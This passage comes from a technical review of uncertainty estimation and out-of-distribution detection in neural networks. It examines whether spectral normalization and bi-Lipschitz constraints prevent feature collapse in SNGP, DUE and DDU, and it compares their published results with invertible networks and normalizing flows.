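The Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 first expands an image from 3,072 numbers to 163,840, and its strided layers then reduce these to 40,960. This is still far more than the input had, so up to that point the dimension theorem does not rule out an extractor that keeps all images apart. The main loss comes from the last step, which replaces each of 640 channels with its average. An average retains only frequency zero, so even if the bound held throughout the network, it would guarantee only that differences in the average values of the input channels are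 preserved, such as differences in the overall colour of a photograph.

### Checks on trained networks

Since exact constants are too hard to compute, Smith and colleagues tested samples of data instead. They first adapted their Wide ResNets to the theory by adding blur filters before downsampling, moving batch normalization out of g to between the blocks, and removing the learned convolution that ordinary ResNets often place on the skip connection of a downsampling block. These networks should therefore preserve coarse differences more easily than standard ones.

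On FashionMNIST, low-frequency domination held for 86% of inputs but for only 18% to 54% of intermediate feature maps, depending on the layer and the bound. On CIFAR-10 it held for 66% of inputs. The condition therefore fails too often to explain how these networks behave.

The conclusion held much more often. On FashionMNIST, g always shrank the coarse part of the difference when the bounds were below 1, and did so in at least 85% of cases with looser bounds or none. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the first block did so in only 55% to 69% of cases without a strict bound. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger network, the conclusion held for every block in every case, even without normalization.

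The perfect scores for Lipschitz constants below 1 may mean little, because Smith and colleagues describe the check in two ways. In one, g acts on the full feature maps and the filter then extracts the coarse part of the result. In the other, the filter acts first and g is applied only to the coarse part. A g with a Lipschitz constant below 1 always passes the second version because it shrinks every difference between its inputs, so only the first version would test the theorem.

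The results without normalization are harder to reconcile with the case for the constraint. If passing this check protects a network from collapse, ordinary training already provides most of that protection and spectral normalization adds little. But if a network can pass and still collapse, the high pass rates are not evidence for the constraint. The check also compares images from the same dataset, so it doesn't measure the distance between a familiar image and an OoD one, which matters most for detection.

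Smith and colleagues measured detection as well. These are their averages over runs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Bound c | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 0.95 | 94.6% | 0.917 | 0.868 |
| 0.99 | 94.9% | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
| 9 | 95.6% | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| None | 95.5% | 0.956 | 0.902 |

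Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those without normalization had the highest AUROC on both OoD sets, SVHN and CIFAR-100. For SVHN, most of the differences are within the variation between runs. For CIFAR-100, the harder test, the strict bounds did worst, at about 0.03 below no normalization, which is several times the reported variation. Networks trained on FashionMNIST with a bound of 0.9 detected MNIST slightly better than those without normalization (0.988 against 0.983), but that gap is within the variation. The bounds that come closest to satisfying the theory thus gave no clear benefit.

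### Searching for inputs that share features

The path along ignored directions can become a search, but computing a full Jacobian at every step takes too long for a large network. Smith and colleagues use a single gradient instead. They start from an image x₀ with a tiny perturbation and repeat the following steps:

1. Choose a random direction v.
2. Compute the gradient of the feature distance ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ with respect to the current image x.
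3. Subtract from v its component along that gradient.
4. Move x a small step in the remaining direction.

To first order, each step leaves the feature distance unchanged. The initial perturbation is necessary because a distance of zero has no usable gradient. Errors from the finite steps accumulate, so the features drift slowly.

On CIFAR-10, the search moved images by about 4.5 units. The features moved by 0.67 without normalization and by 0.89 with a bound of 0.9. This is weak evidence that the constraint helps, because the scale of the features can differ between networks. When the search was restricted to coarse changes, the features moved less, by 0.48 without normalization and 0.63 with it. Fine changes moved them by 0.69 and 0.90. If blocks preserved coarse differences best, coarse changes should have moved the features more than fine ones did.

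The changes were small. A change of 4.5 units spread over 3,072 numbers is about 0.08 per number, which is faint noise or shading if the pixel values have the usual standard deviation of 1. A good classifier should be insensitive to much of this. The search therefore shows that networks can shrink distances severely, but not that they confuse pictures of different things.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* describes a search that gets closer to that by moving an image towards a chosen target instead of in random directions. At each step, the search removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence, then adds a small correction to keep the confidence high. Starting from a photograph of a goose, it produced an image that people would take for a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it showed a goose. The search also worked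 on networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. However, it holds only the confidence constant, so it doesn't show that the hundreds of features used to compute that confidence are also the same for both images.

Smith and colleagues also tried to prevent coarse collapse by adding a low-pass filter after every residual block, which forces the differences between feature maps to stay coarse. They then searched for changes that left the features nearly the same, and found fine ones but no coarse ones. They report a large loss of accuracy but give no figure. The loss is unsurprising because the filters remove fine detail throughout the network, including detail that separates the classes.

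### Whether approximate preservation is enough

Liu and colleagues accept the dimension theorem and cite it in the journal version of SNGP. They argue that strict preservation is probably undesirable anyway, and aim only to preserve distances approximately. They add that real data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and that a large reduction in dimension can still approximately preserve distances.

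This reply is mathematically sound. The theorem rules out preserving distances throughout an open region, and a manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space contains no such region. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which applies to finite sets of points, implies that a suitable random linear map into about 530 dimensions can keep the distance between every pair of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images within 0.71 to 1.22 times its original size, apart from a common scaling factor. The 640 features of a Wide ResNet would be enough.

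*Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (2025) proves a related result for a method that encodes sets of n points in d dimensions. A random projection can reduce the method's output to a number of dimensions proportional to nd. With high probability, the projection decreases the lower Lipschitz constant and increases the upper one by at most a small chosen fraction.

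Unlike a classifier, a random projection does not depend on labels, so it is as likely to preserve the distance to an OoD image as to a familiar one. Training a classifier adapts its map to the labels, which can remove the differences that would reveal an OoD input.

SNGP also does not enforce a lower bound on the manifold. L₁ is zero on the space of all images, and with c = 6 the theorem on residual blocks gives no positive value on the manifold either, although the term "approximate preservation" suggests a small but positive L₁. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) instead adds the condition to the training objective, along with a separate constraint to keep the map one-to-one. This addresses the data manifold directly but leaves open what happens to inputs outside it.

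The earlier map f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ shows that a map can preserve every distance on the data manifold and still lose all information about departures from it. If all the training data lie on the line x₂ = 0, the map preserves the distances between them exactly, but it gives every point (x₁, x₂) the same output as (x₁, 0).

With more dimensions, the two goals compete for features. Suppose that natural photographs of CIFAR-10 size lie on a 100-dimensional manifold, with 2,972 independent directions leading away from it. A smooth extractor with 640 features that is sensitive to all 100 directions along the manifold can register at most 540 of the others. Small departures in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 2,432, leave the features almost unchanged.

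How serious this is depends on the OoD inputs. Liu and colleagues consider a manifold of all natural inputs, with the familiar ones as one part. For a weather chatbot, the OoD inputs are ordinary sentences about anything else. An extractor that preserved distances over the whole manifold would keep these sentences apart from weather questions. But the training data cover only the familiar part, so the classification loss does little to preserve distances elsewhere. Sensor faults, damaged scans and artificial noise may lie off the manifold, where Liu and colleagues' argument does not apply.

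Liu and colleagues suggest another way the constraint might help. They argue that training without it stretches the features strongly along the few directions that predict the label, which makes all other differences relatively small. Spectral normalization limits this stretching. This explanation relies only on the upper bound, so the dimension theorem does not affect it. If an extractor multiplies x₁ by 100 and x₂ by 0.1, limiting the first factor to 2 makes a change in x₂ fifty times larger relative to the spread of the training features along x₁. The limit does not help if the extractor multiplies x₂ by zero, because a change in x₂ then has no effect on the features.

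## DUE and DDU: the same constraint with other uncertainty heads

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) use the same kind of feature extractor as SNGP, a residual network with spectral normalization, but change the head. DUE uses a different approximation to a Gaussian process. DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier, then fits a simple density to its features.

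### Deep kernel learning with inducing points

Deep kernel learning applies a Gaussian process's kernel to a network's features. It trains the network together with the kernel's length scale l, which determines how far apart two feature vectors can be and still count as similar. SNGP does much the same, so DUE's head differs from SNGP's mainly in how it avoids the large matrix that an exact Gaussian process requires.

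DUE summarizes the training set by m inducing points. These are artificial feature vectors, and the function values u at those vectors stand in for the training data. DUE learns their positions and a normal distribution q(u) over their values, and the cost falls from the cube of the number of examples N to about m²N. The training objective is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability that the model gives to the training labels after averaging over all its functions:

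Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | Fᵢ)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u)).

Here Fᵢ is the value of the Gaussian process at training example i. The first term measures how well the model fits the labels. The second penalizes the distance between q(u) and the prior p(u), the distribution of u before any data is observed. Both terms work with small batches, so DUE trains by ordinary gradient descent.

Ten inducing points are enough on CIFAR-10, where Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy with ten and 95.5% with a thousand. The features form a cluster for each class, and DUE starts the inducing points at cluster centres found in the features of 1,000 training images. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds with DUE, compared with 103 seconds for a softmax network.

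DUE uses inducing points because SNGP's random features can become overconfident on large datasets. With a single inducing point and a kernel amplitude of 1, the variance at a new input is 1 − (1 − s)k², where k is the kernel value between the input and the inducing point, and s is the learned variance of u, the function's value at the inducing point. More data can push s towards zero, but an input with k = 0 keeps the full variance of 1. SNGP's random cosine features do not shrink to zero far from the data, so enough examples can determine all their weights and reduce the variance everywhere. In a one-dimensional regression test with 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was high in a gap between the data. With a million points, its uncertainty was as low in the gap as at the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both dataset sizes.

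### Whether the training objective causes collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that deep kernel learning encourages feature collapse through its own objective. For regression with targets y, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training examples and σ² is the noise variance. The second term measures the fit to the data. The first is a complexity penalty, which is smaller when the examples are strongly correlated.

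Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, showed that the best kernel amplitude fixes the data-fit term at −N/2. They argue that training then mainly reduces the complexity penalty, which a flexible network can do by making the examples look alike, and that this can cause worse overfitting than in an ordinary network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues extend the argument to feature collapse. If the network gives two examples the same features and the noise tends to zero, the determinant in the complexity penalty tends to zero and the likelihood can grow without limit.

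Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best amplitude depends on the targets and the kernel, so substituting it into the formula brings back a data-fit term. They note that a larger length scale also correlates the examples, but ordinary Gaussian processes do not learn very large length scales.

Two examples are enough to show that both sides are partly right. Let ρ be the kernel value between them, and assume no noise and the amplitude that maximizes the likelihood. If both targets are 1, the log marginal likelihood is ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) plus a constant, which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1 and the examples merge. If the targets are 1 and −1, the sign of the logarithmic term flips, and the likelihood falls without limit instead. The objective therefore rewards merging examples that have the same target,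 but it does not reward merging all examples.

This still doesn't directly explain why OoD inputs collapse, because the objective contains only training examples. They probably collapse because a network can merge the examples of a class by discarding whatever distinguishes them, and an OoD input may differ from the class only in the discarded information. Cross-entropy creates a similar incentive, so the problem is not specific to deep kernel learning.

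A bi-Lipschitz constraint also doesn't remove the incentive to correlate examples, since increasing l has the same effect on K as shrinking all the features equally. The constraint only limits how unevenly the network can shrink different directions. Training on small batches, as DUE does with batches of 128, may also help. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports that small batches reduce overfitting in deep kernel learning.

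### DUE with and without the constraint

On the two moons dataset, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with a version that used a plain feed-forward network. DUE's uncertainty was low along the two crescents and high elsewhere, including in the gap between them. The feed-forward version's uncertainty stayed low even far from the data. Because this version lacks both skip connections and spectral normalization, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

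The image experiment has a larger confound, because the constrained models were Wide ResNets and the unconstrained ones were VGG-19 networks, an older design without skip connections. The experiment tested two earlier deep kernel methods with and without the constraint: GPDNN, on which DUE builds, and SV-DKL, which restricts the inducing points to a grid. GPDNN with the constraint is essentially DUE, and it reached an AUROC of 0.958 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.876 without the constraint. SV-DKL reached 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498, chance level, without it.

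The change of architecture could explain most of GPDNN's gain of 0.082. In the DDU experiments, a plain softmax classifier, with no constraint and no distance-based head, scored 0.858 on the same task with the similar VGG-16 and 0.944 with a Wide ResNet, a difference of 0.086. SV-DKL's failure is too large for architecture alone to explain, and GPDNN did much better with the same VGG-19, so the failure must also depend on how SV-DKL's head and the network train together.

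A second comparison used Wide ResNets throughout. DUE scored 0.958, compared with 0.940 for both SNGP and DUQ, 0.932 for a softmax model and 0.967 for a five-member ensemble. DUE's accuracy was 95.6%, and the softmax model's was 96.2%. DUE's advantage over SNGP suggests that the head matters, although DUE also constrains batch normalization. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did not train DUE on a Wide ResNet without spectral normalization, so the contribution of spectral normalization is unknown.

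*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared versions of DUE and a density-based method trained with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. It attributes most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections. The full constraint could improve detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or medical images. It also made networks trained on ordinary digits less accurate on coloured ones, probably because the networks kept colour information that the task did not need.

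### Predicting treatment effects

DUE also works for regression, which DUQ's binary cross-entropy loss does not allow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on about 750 records from the Infant Health and Development Program. The model predicts a person's outcome with and without treatment, y₁ and y₀. The mean of y₁ − y₀ estimates the treatment effect, and the variance of y₁ − y₀ measures the uncertainty. If the training data contain no similar people who received the treatment, or none who went without it, the variance should be high and the model should refer the case to an expert.

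The table gives the error in the predicted effect for the remaining cases, averaged over 1,000 trials. In the shifted version of the data, the test population differs more from the training population. BTARNet is a neural network that estimates uncertainty using dropout, and the ensemble combines five networks of the same type.

| Method | Original data, 10% referred at random | Original data, 10% referred by uncertainty | Shifted data, 50% referred at random | Shifted data, 50% referred by uncertainty |
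|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTARNet | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column, even when the referrals were random, so part of its advantage comes from better predictions. On the original data, referring cases by uncertainty also reduced DUE's error the most, by 47%, against 33% for the ensemble and 31% for BTARNet. On the shifted data, where recognizing unfamiliar people should matter more, the reductions were 36% for DUE, 32% for the ensemble and 45% for BTARNet.

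The network here is small and fully connected, with c = 0.95, so it comes closer than any of the image models to meeting the conditions of the theorem on residual blocks. The guarantee is still weak, because three blocks at a = 0.95 give an L₂/L₁ of 39³, or about 59,000. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report no version without the constraint, so these results support DUE as a whole, not spectral normalization specifically.

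### DDU: a softmax classifier with one Gaussian per class

DUE measures uncertainty in classification by the entropy of its averaged prediction, which can be high for an ambiguous image as well as an unfamiliar one. Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to distinguish these two cases. They also asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are necessary once the features are well regularized.

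DDU first trains a softmax classifier with cross-entropy in the usual way. It then passes the training set through the network once and computes, for each class c, the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of the features and the share π_c of examples in that class. The density at a new feature vector z is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where N is the normal density. A low q(z) means high epistemic uncertainty, and DDU ignores the softmax output. If q(z) is high, the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. The threshold needs no OoD examples, since it can be set from the densities of the training data.

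DDU makes two further changes to the extractor that are meant to increase sensitivity. Where a skip connection shrinks the image, DDU averages each block of four pixels, whereas an ordinary ResNet reads only one of the four. DDU also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class requires many examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but a Wide ResNet has 640 features, so the matrix has rank at most 499 and cannot be inverted. An implementation must add a correction, such as a small constant on the diagonal, before it can compute the density. In directions where a class's training features do not vary, that constant determines how unusual a new input appears.

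### Why one score cannot serve both purposes

For an ensemble, or any other collection of models weighted by plausibility, total uncertainty splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = mutual information + average entropy of the members' predictions.

The mutual information measures how much the members disagree, which is epistemic uncertainty. For familiar inputs, the average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

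Suppose every member of an ensemble gives an ambiguous digit a 50% probability for each of two classes. The total entropy is 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement. Also suppose that, for an unfamiliar image, half of the members give 99% to the first class and the other half give 99% to the second. The average prediction is again 50% for each class, so the total entropy is still 0.69, but each member's entropy is only 0.06. Each network is therefore more certain about the unfamiliar image than about the ambiguous digit.

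Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same total entropy but the ensemble disagrees more about the first, at least some members must give the first input lower softmax entropy. An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs through disagreement, so the softmax entropy of its individual members cannot be a reliable guide to epistemic uncertainty. The result concerns pairs of inputs with similar total entropy and does not show that every softmax network fails. Softmax entropy can still detect unfamiliar inputs well in datasets with few ambiguous images.

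The density cannot replace softmax entropy either. A point between two classes may have a high density because both classes are common there, and q(z) alone does not show how evenly they are mixed. The fitted Gaussians also give class probabilities, but a model with one Gaussian per class usually cannot maximize both terms of the joint log-likelihood, log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z), where the first term measures how well it predicts labels and the second how well it fits the features. On CIFAR-10, classifying by the Gaussians gave almost the same accuracy as softmax, 95.9% against 96.0%, but nearly twice the calibration error, 4.1% against 2.2%.

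### The experiment with ambiguous digits

To test the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which combines 60,000 ordinary MNIST digits with 60,000 ambiguous ones. They made each ambiguous digit by blending the internal codes of two digits in a generative model, and drew its labels from an ensemble's predictions. They used FashionMNIST's images of clothing as OoD inputs.

Softmax entropy detected the clothing with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 in all three networks tested. The density's AUROC varied much more, from 0.714 with LeNet (a small early convolutional network) to 0.890 with VGG-16 and 0.999 with a ResNet-18 that used spectral normalization. Good features evidently matter for the density, but the comparison did not include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalization, so it does not show that the constraint produced those features.

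The DDU paper also tested the scores in active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses which examples people should label next. This tests epistemic uncertainty more directly than OoD detection does, because labelling an ambiguous digit teaches the model little. The training set started with 20 labelled digits and grew by five at a time from a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, and DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 did clearly worse than DDU. An ensemble that used mutual information did well, but one that used total entropy fell behind DDU.

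Mukhoti and colleagues also report, less convincingly, that the average log density of test digits rises as the training set grows, as it should if density tracks epistemic uncertainty. The average was about −270 trillion with 1% of Dirty-MNIST, about −79 trillion with 2%, and −1,279 with 10%. But there are only about 120 training images per class at 1% and 240 at 2% for the ResNet's 512 features, so the covariance matrices have no inverse without a correction. The jump probably reflects this numerical problem more than a change in epistemic uncertainty.

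### Detection results

For OoD detection, Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The five-member ensemble uses total entropy as its uncertainty score. DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
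|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |

DDU had the highest AUROC of the single networks on every test, and it beat or nearly matched the ensemble on all but CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was about the same as softmax's. Its AUROC advantage was smaller with some other architectures. For example, with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, DDU detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.938 for softmax.

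On ImageNet, the OoD images came from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because ordinary classifiers are wrongly confident about them. Softmax entropy was therefore close to chance, scoring 0.514 with a ResNet-50. Mutual information from a three-member ensemble scored 0.624, and DDU scored 0.713. With VGG-16, DDU scored only 0.543, below the ensemble's 0.606. The 2021 version of the paper by Mukhoti and colleagues reports a much lower score of 0.594 for DDU with the ResNet-50, but this is still the highest of the methods compared.

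### How much the constraint contributes

The supplement includes the comparison missing from the DUE paper: the same architecture and score with and without spectral normalization.

| Network | Normalized | Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | No | Entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
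| Wide ResNet | No | Density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | Entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | Density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | No | Entropy | 0.858 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| VGG-16 | No | Density | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.757 | 0.743 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | Entropy | 0.875 | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.766 |
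| VGG-16 | Yes | Density | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

For the Wide ResNet, switching from entropy to density without normalization gives about half of DDU's total gain on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, about four-fifths on the other two CIFAR-10 tests, and all of it on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. On CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, however, the switch lowers the AUROC by 0.034, and adding normalization then raises it by 0.050, for a small net gain.

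Normalization produced gains of 0.018 and 0.050 on two of the five tests, both far larger than the reported variation. Mukhoti and colleagues call its effect minimal, which is fair only for the other three tests.

How much each change contributes also depends on the order in which the changes are made. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, normalization does not improve detection with the density score, but it raises detection performance with softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854. Softmax entropy does not measure distance from the training data, so better-preserved distances do not obviously explain this gain. Liu and colleagues found no such benefit for their softmax network on the same pair of datasets.

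Spectral normalization changes VGG-16's density score by at most about 0.004, which fits the theory, since VGG-16 has no skip connections. This result contradicts *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which says that spectral normalization alone prevents collapse by setting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. DDU, however, used a bound of 3 in the digit experiments. Hofman and colleagues more accurately attribute the effect to normalization combined with residual connections, though they still call the map "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

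Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may matter more than normalization. Their evidence is the gap between the Wide ResNet and VGG-16, but these networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy. If residual connections helped mainly by preserving distance, the gap should be wider for density than for softmax entropy. Without normalization, it is narrower on four of the five tests. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, for example, it is 0.068 for density and 0.086 for entropy. The exception is CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the gap is 0.118 for density and only 0.007 for entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test a Wide ResNet without residual connections, which would have isolated the effect of those connections. When they removed the connections from a small network on the two moons dataset, its density no longer followed the data.

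Changing the density model often has a larger effect than normalization. With one covariance matrix shared by all classes, as in the usual Mahalanobis method, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.913 to 0.829, and for CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet from 0.831 to 0.689. The shared matrix was better for SVHN, where it raised the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.984 after training on CIFAR-10 and from 0.875 to 0.925 after training on CIFAR-100.

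Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted their class densities to the features of a trained SNGP network, which changes the score but not the feature extractor. AUROC rose on four of the five tests, by 0.003 to 0.025, and fell by 0.012 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. DDU's success is therefore mainly evidence for the density score. Normalization also helps in Wide ResNets, but how much varies greatly between datasets.

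The density score works better on some kinds of unfamiliar input than on others. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* tested 18 methods on telling normal ImageNet photographs from mildly corrupted ones, and DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis method, which also fits Gaussians to the features but uses no spectral normalization, came first. However, it had been tuned on the same corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger.

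## Networks that preserve information by construction or by an added loss

Image classifiers with spectral normalization can still map different inputs to the same features, because their bounds are loose and their later layers reduce the number of dimensions. An invertible network always maps different inputs to different outputs. If feature collapse were the main obstacle to detection, such a network should detect OoD inputs well.

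### Invertible layers

Dinh and colleagues introduced a simple invertible layer in 2014, now called a coupling layer. It splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes (a, b + m(a)), where m is any neural network. The first half passes through unchanged, so anyone who has the output can compute m(a) again and subtract it to recover b. The next layer usually swaps the halves, so both eventually change.

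Invertible residual networks use the ordinary residual block y = x + g(x) but hold the Lipschitz constant a of g below 1. To recover x from y, one starts with x = y and repeats the step x ← y − g(x). Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most a, so with a = 0.5 ten steps reduce it about a thousandfold. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that this restriction prevents the network from representing even the map f(x) = −x.

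Both designs have as many outputs as inputs, so the dimension theorem does not rule out a lower bound. But invertibility does not guarantee a useful one, because it only requires different inputs to have different outputs. For example, a coupling layer with m(a) = 100a maps (0, 0) to itself and (1, −100) to (1, 0), so two inputs about 100 units apart end up 1 unit apart. With m(a) = a², there is no positive lower bound, because (0, 0) and (t, −t²) end up t units apart, which for large t is about t times closer than they started.

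Invertible residual blocks have a positive lower bound, but over many blocks it can be so small that the inverse exists mathematically but can't be computed accurately. With ten blocks at a = 0.9, the inverse could magnify a rounding error ten billion times, and single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Behrmann and others, which found that commonly used invertible networks suffer from such "exploding inverses" and can stop being invertible numerically.

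Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried an invertible feature extractor with DUQ's head. It worked on the two moons dataset, but on larger datasets its accuracy and uncertainty estimates were poor. One obstacle was memory, since a network without pooling must carry the full size of the input through every layer. They concluded that reducing the dimension is an important part of why these models work.

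They give no figures for the larger datasets, so the failure may be mostly an optimization problem. But DUQ's loss could also explain it, because it pulls all the images of a class towards one centroid. Photographs of cats differ in background, lighting and pose, and an ordinary extractor can discard much of this variation. An invertible extractor has to carry all of it to the output, where the head's matrix Wₖ must remove it. That matrix can map different feature vectors to the same point, so collapse can still occur in the head.

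### Why a flow can give unfamiliar images a high likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that serves as a density model. It maps images to vectors that should follow a standard normal distribution N, and the log density of an image is

log p(x) = log N(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where the determinant of the Jacobian J measures how much f expands volumes around x. Training raises this quantity on the training images. The obvious detector then flags any image with a low density.

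Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this detector can do worse than chance. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN's images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images, which puts the AUROC below 0.5. Their explanation was that the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less around them. For a simplified flow, they showed that lower variance can be enough to raise the likelihood, and reducing the contrast of images also raised it.

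A model with no learned features behaves the same way. Suppose the 3,072 values of a familiar image are independent and standard normal, the density model is exactly right, and the values of OoD images have half the standard deviation. The average log density is −½ · 3,072 · (log 2π + 1) for familiar images and −½ · 3,072 · (log 2π + 0.25) for OoD images. The OoD images therefore score 1,152 higher on average, so their density is typically e¹¹⁵² times greater.

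A detector that flags unusually high or low sums of squared pixel values would still separate these low-contrast images from familiar ones almost perfectly. The sum is about 3,072 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 78, and about 768 for the low-contrast ones. The features here are the pixels themselves, so there is no feature collapse, and the failure comes only from using density as the score.

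Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows trained on images mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, along with transformations that suit images in general, and learn much less about the objects in the training set. In a smooth picture of a house number, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the flow assigns the picture a high density whatever it shows. Detection of unfamiliar images improved when they trained flows on the features of a pre-trained image classifier instead of on pixels.

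Feature collapse and a misleading likelihood need different remedies. After feature collapse, no score computed from the features helps. When a flow assigns a high density to an image of a house number, its output still determines the image exactly, so a different score may identify the image as unfamiliar.

Ren and colleagues (2019) tried another score, the ratio between the likelihood under a full generative model and the likelihood under a model of background statistics, so that whatever both models capture cancels out. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list its results beside their own. The ratio reached an AUROC of 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.955 for DUQ, and 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.927 for DUQ. The generative model behind the FashionMNIST result, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, took much more computation to train than DUQ's three-layer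 network. It also doesn't measure whether a classifier's prediction for a familiar image is reliable.

Flows can also replace the Gaussian densities in DDU. Dirmeier, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection using surjective normalizing flows*, fitted flows to the features of a Transformer that predicts where a person will go next. They used simulated movement data and created OoD datasets by changing how often people explore new places. They tested an ordinary flow and one in which two of the ten layers reduce the dimension. Each of these two layers splits its input into two parts, transforms one and passes it on, and models the other with a conditional density. They gave up strict invertibility in this second flow in the hope of a better density.

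Dirmeier and colleagues call the reducing layers crucial for reliable detection, but their figures support a weaker claim. They compared the average log density of 100 random training examples with that of 100 examples from each of the other datasets. For three of the shifted datasets, the average p-values were below 10⁻⁸ with the ordinary flow and below 10⁻¹⁹ with the modified one, so both detected the shifts easily. A Gaussian mixture detected none of them. With samples of 200, both flows also gave the familiar test set a p-value of about 0.01, which would count as a false alarm at the usual 5% level. The flows had fitted the training data better than the test data, which a large enough sample reveals.

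Telling groups of examples apart is also much easier than detecting a single OoD input. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and their means differ by one standard deviation, comparing samples of 100 from each gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹¹, but the AUROC for single inputs is only 0.76.

### Bi-Lipschitz constants set by design

Invertible layers lack a useful lower bound, but a designer can build one in. The network f(x) = h(x) + αx that Kinoshita and Toyoizumi placed in DUQ gets its lower bound, α, from the second term. Its upper bound, α + β, depends on how it computes the first:

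h(x) is the y that maximizes ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y).

Here F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β), where G is a neural network. G is convex in its input because most of its weights are non-negative and its activations are convex and non-decreasing.

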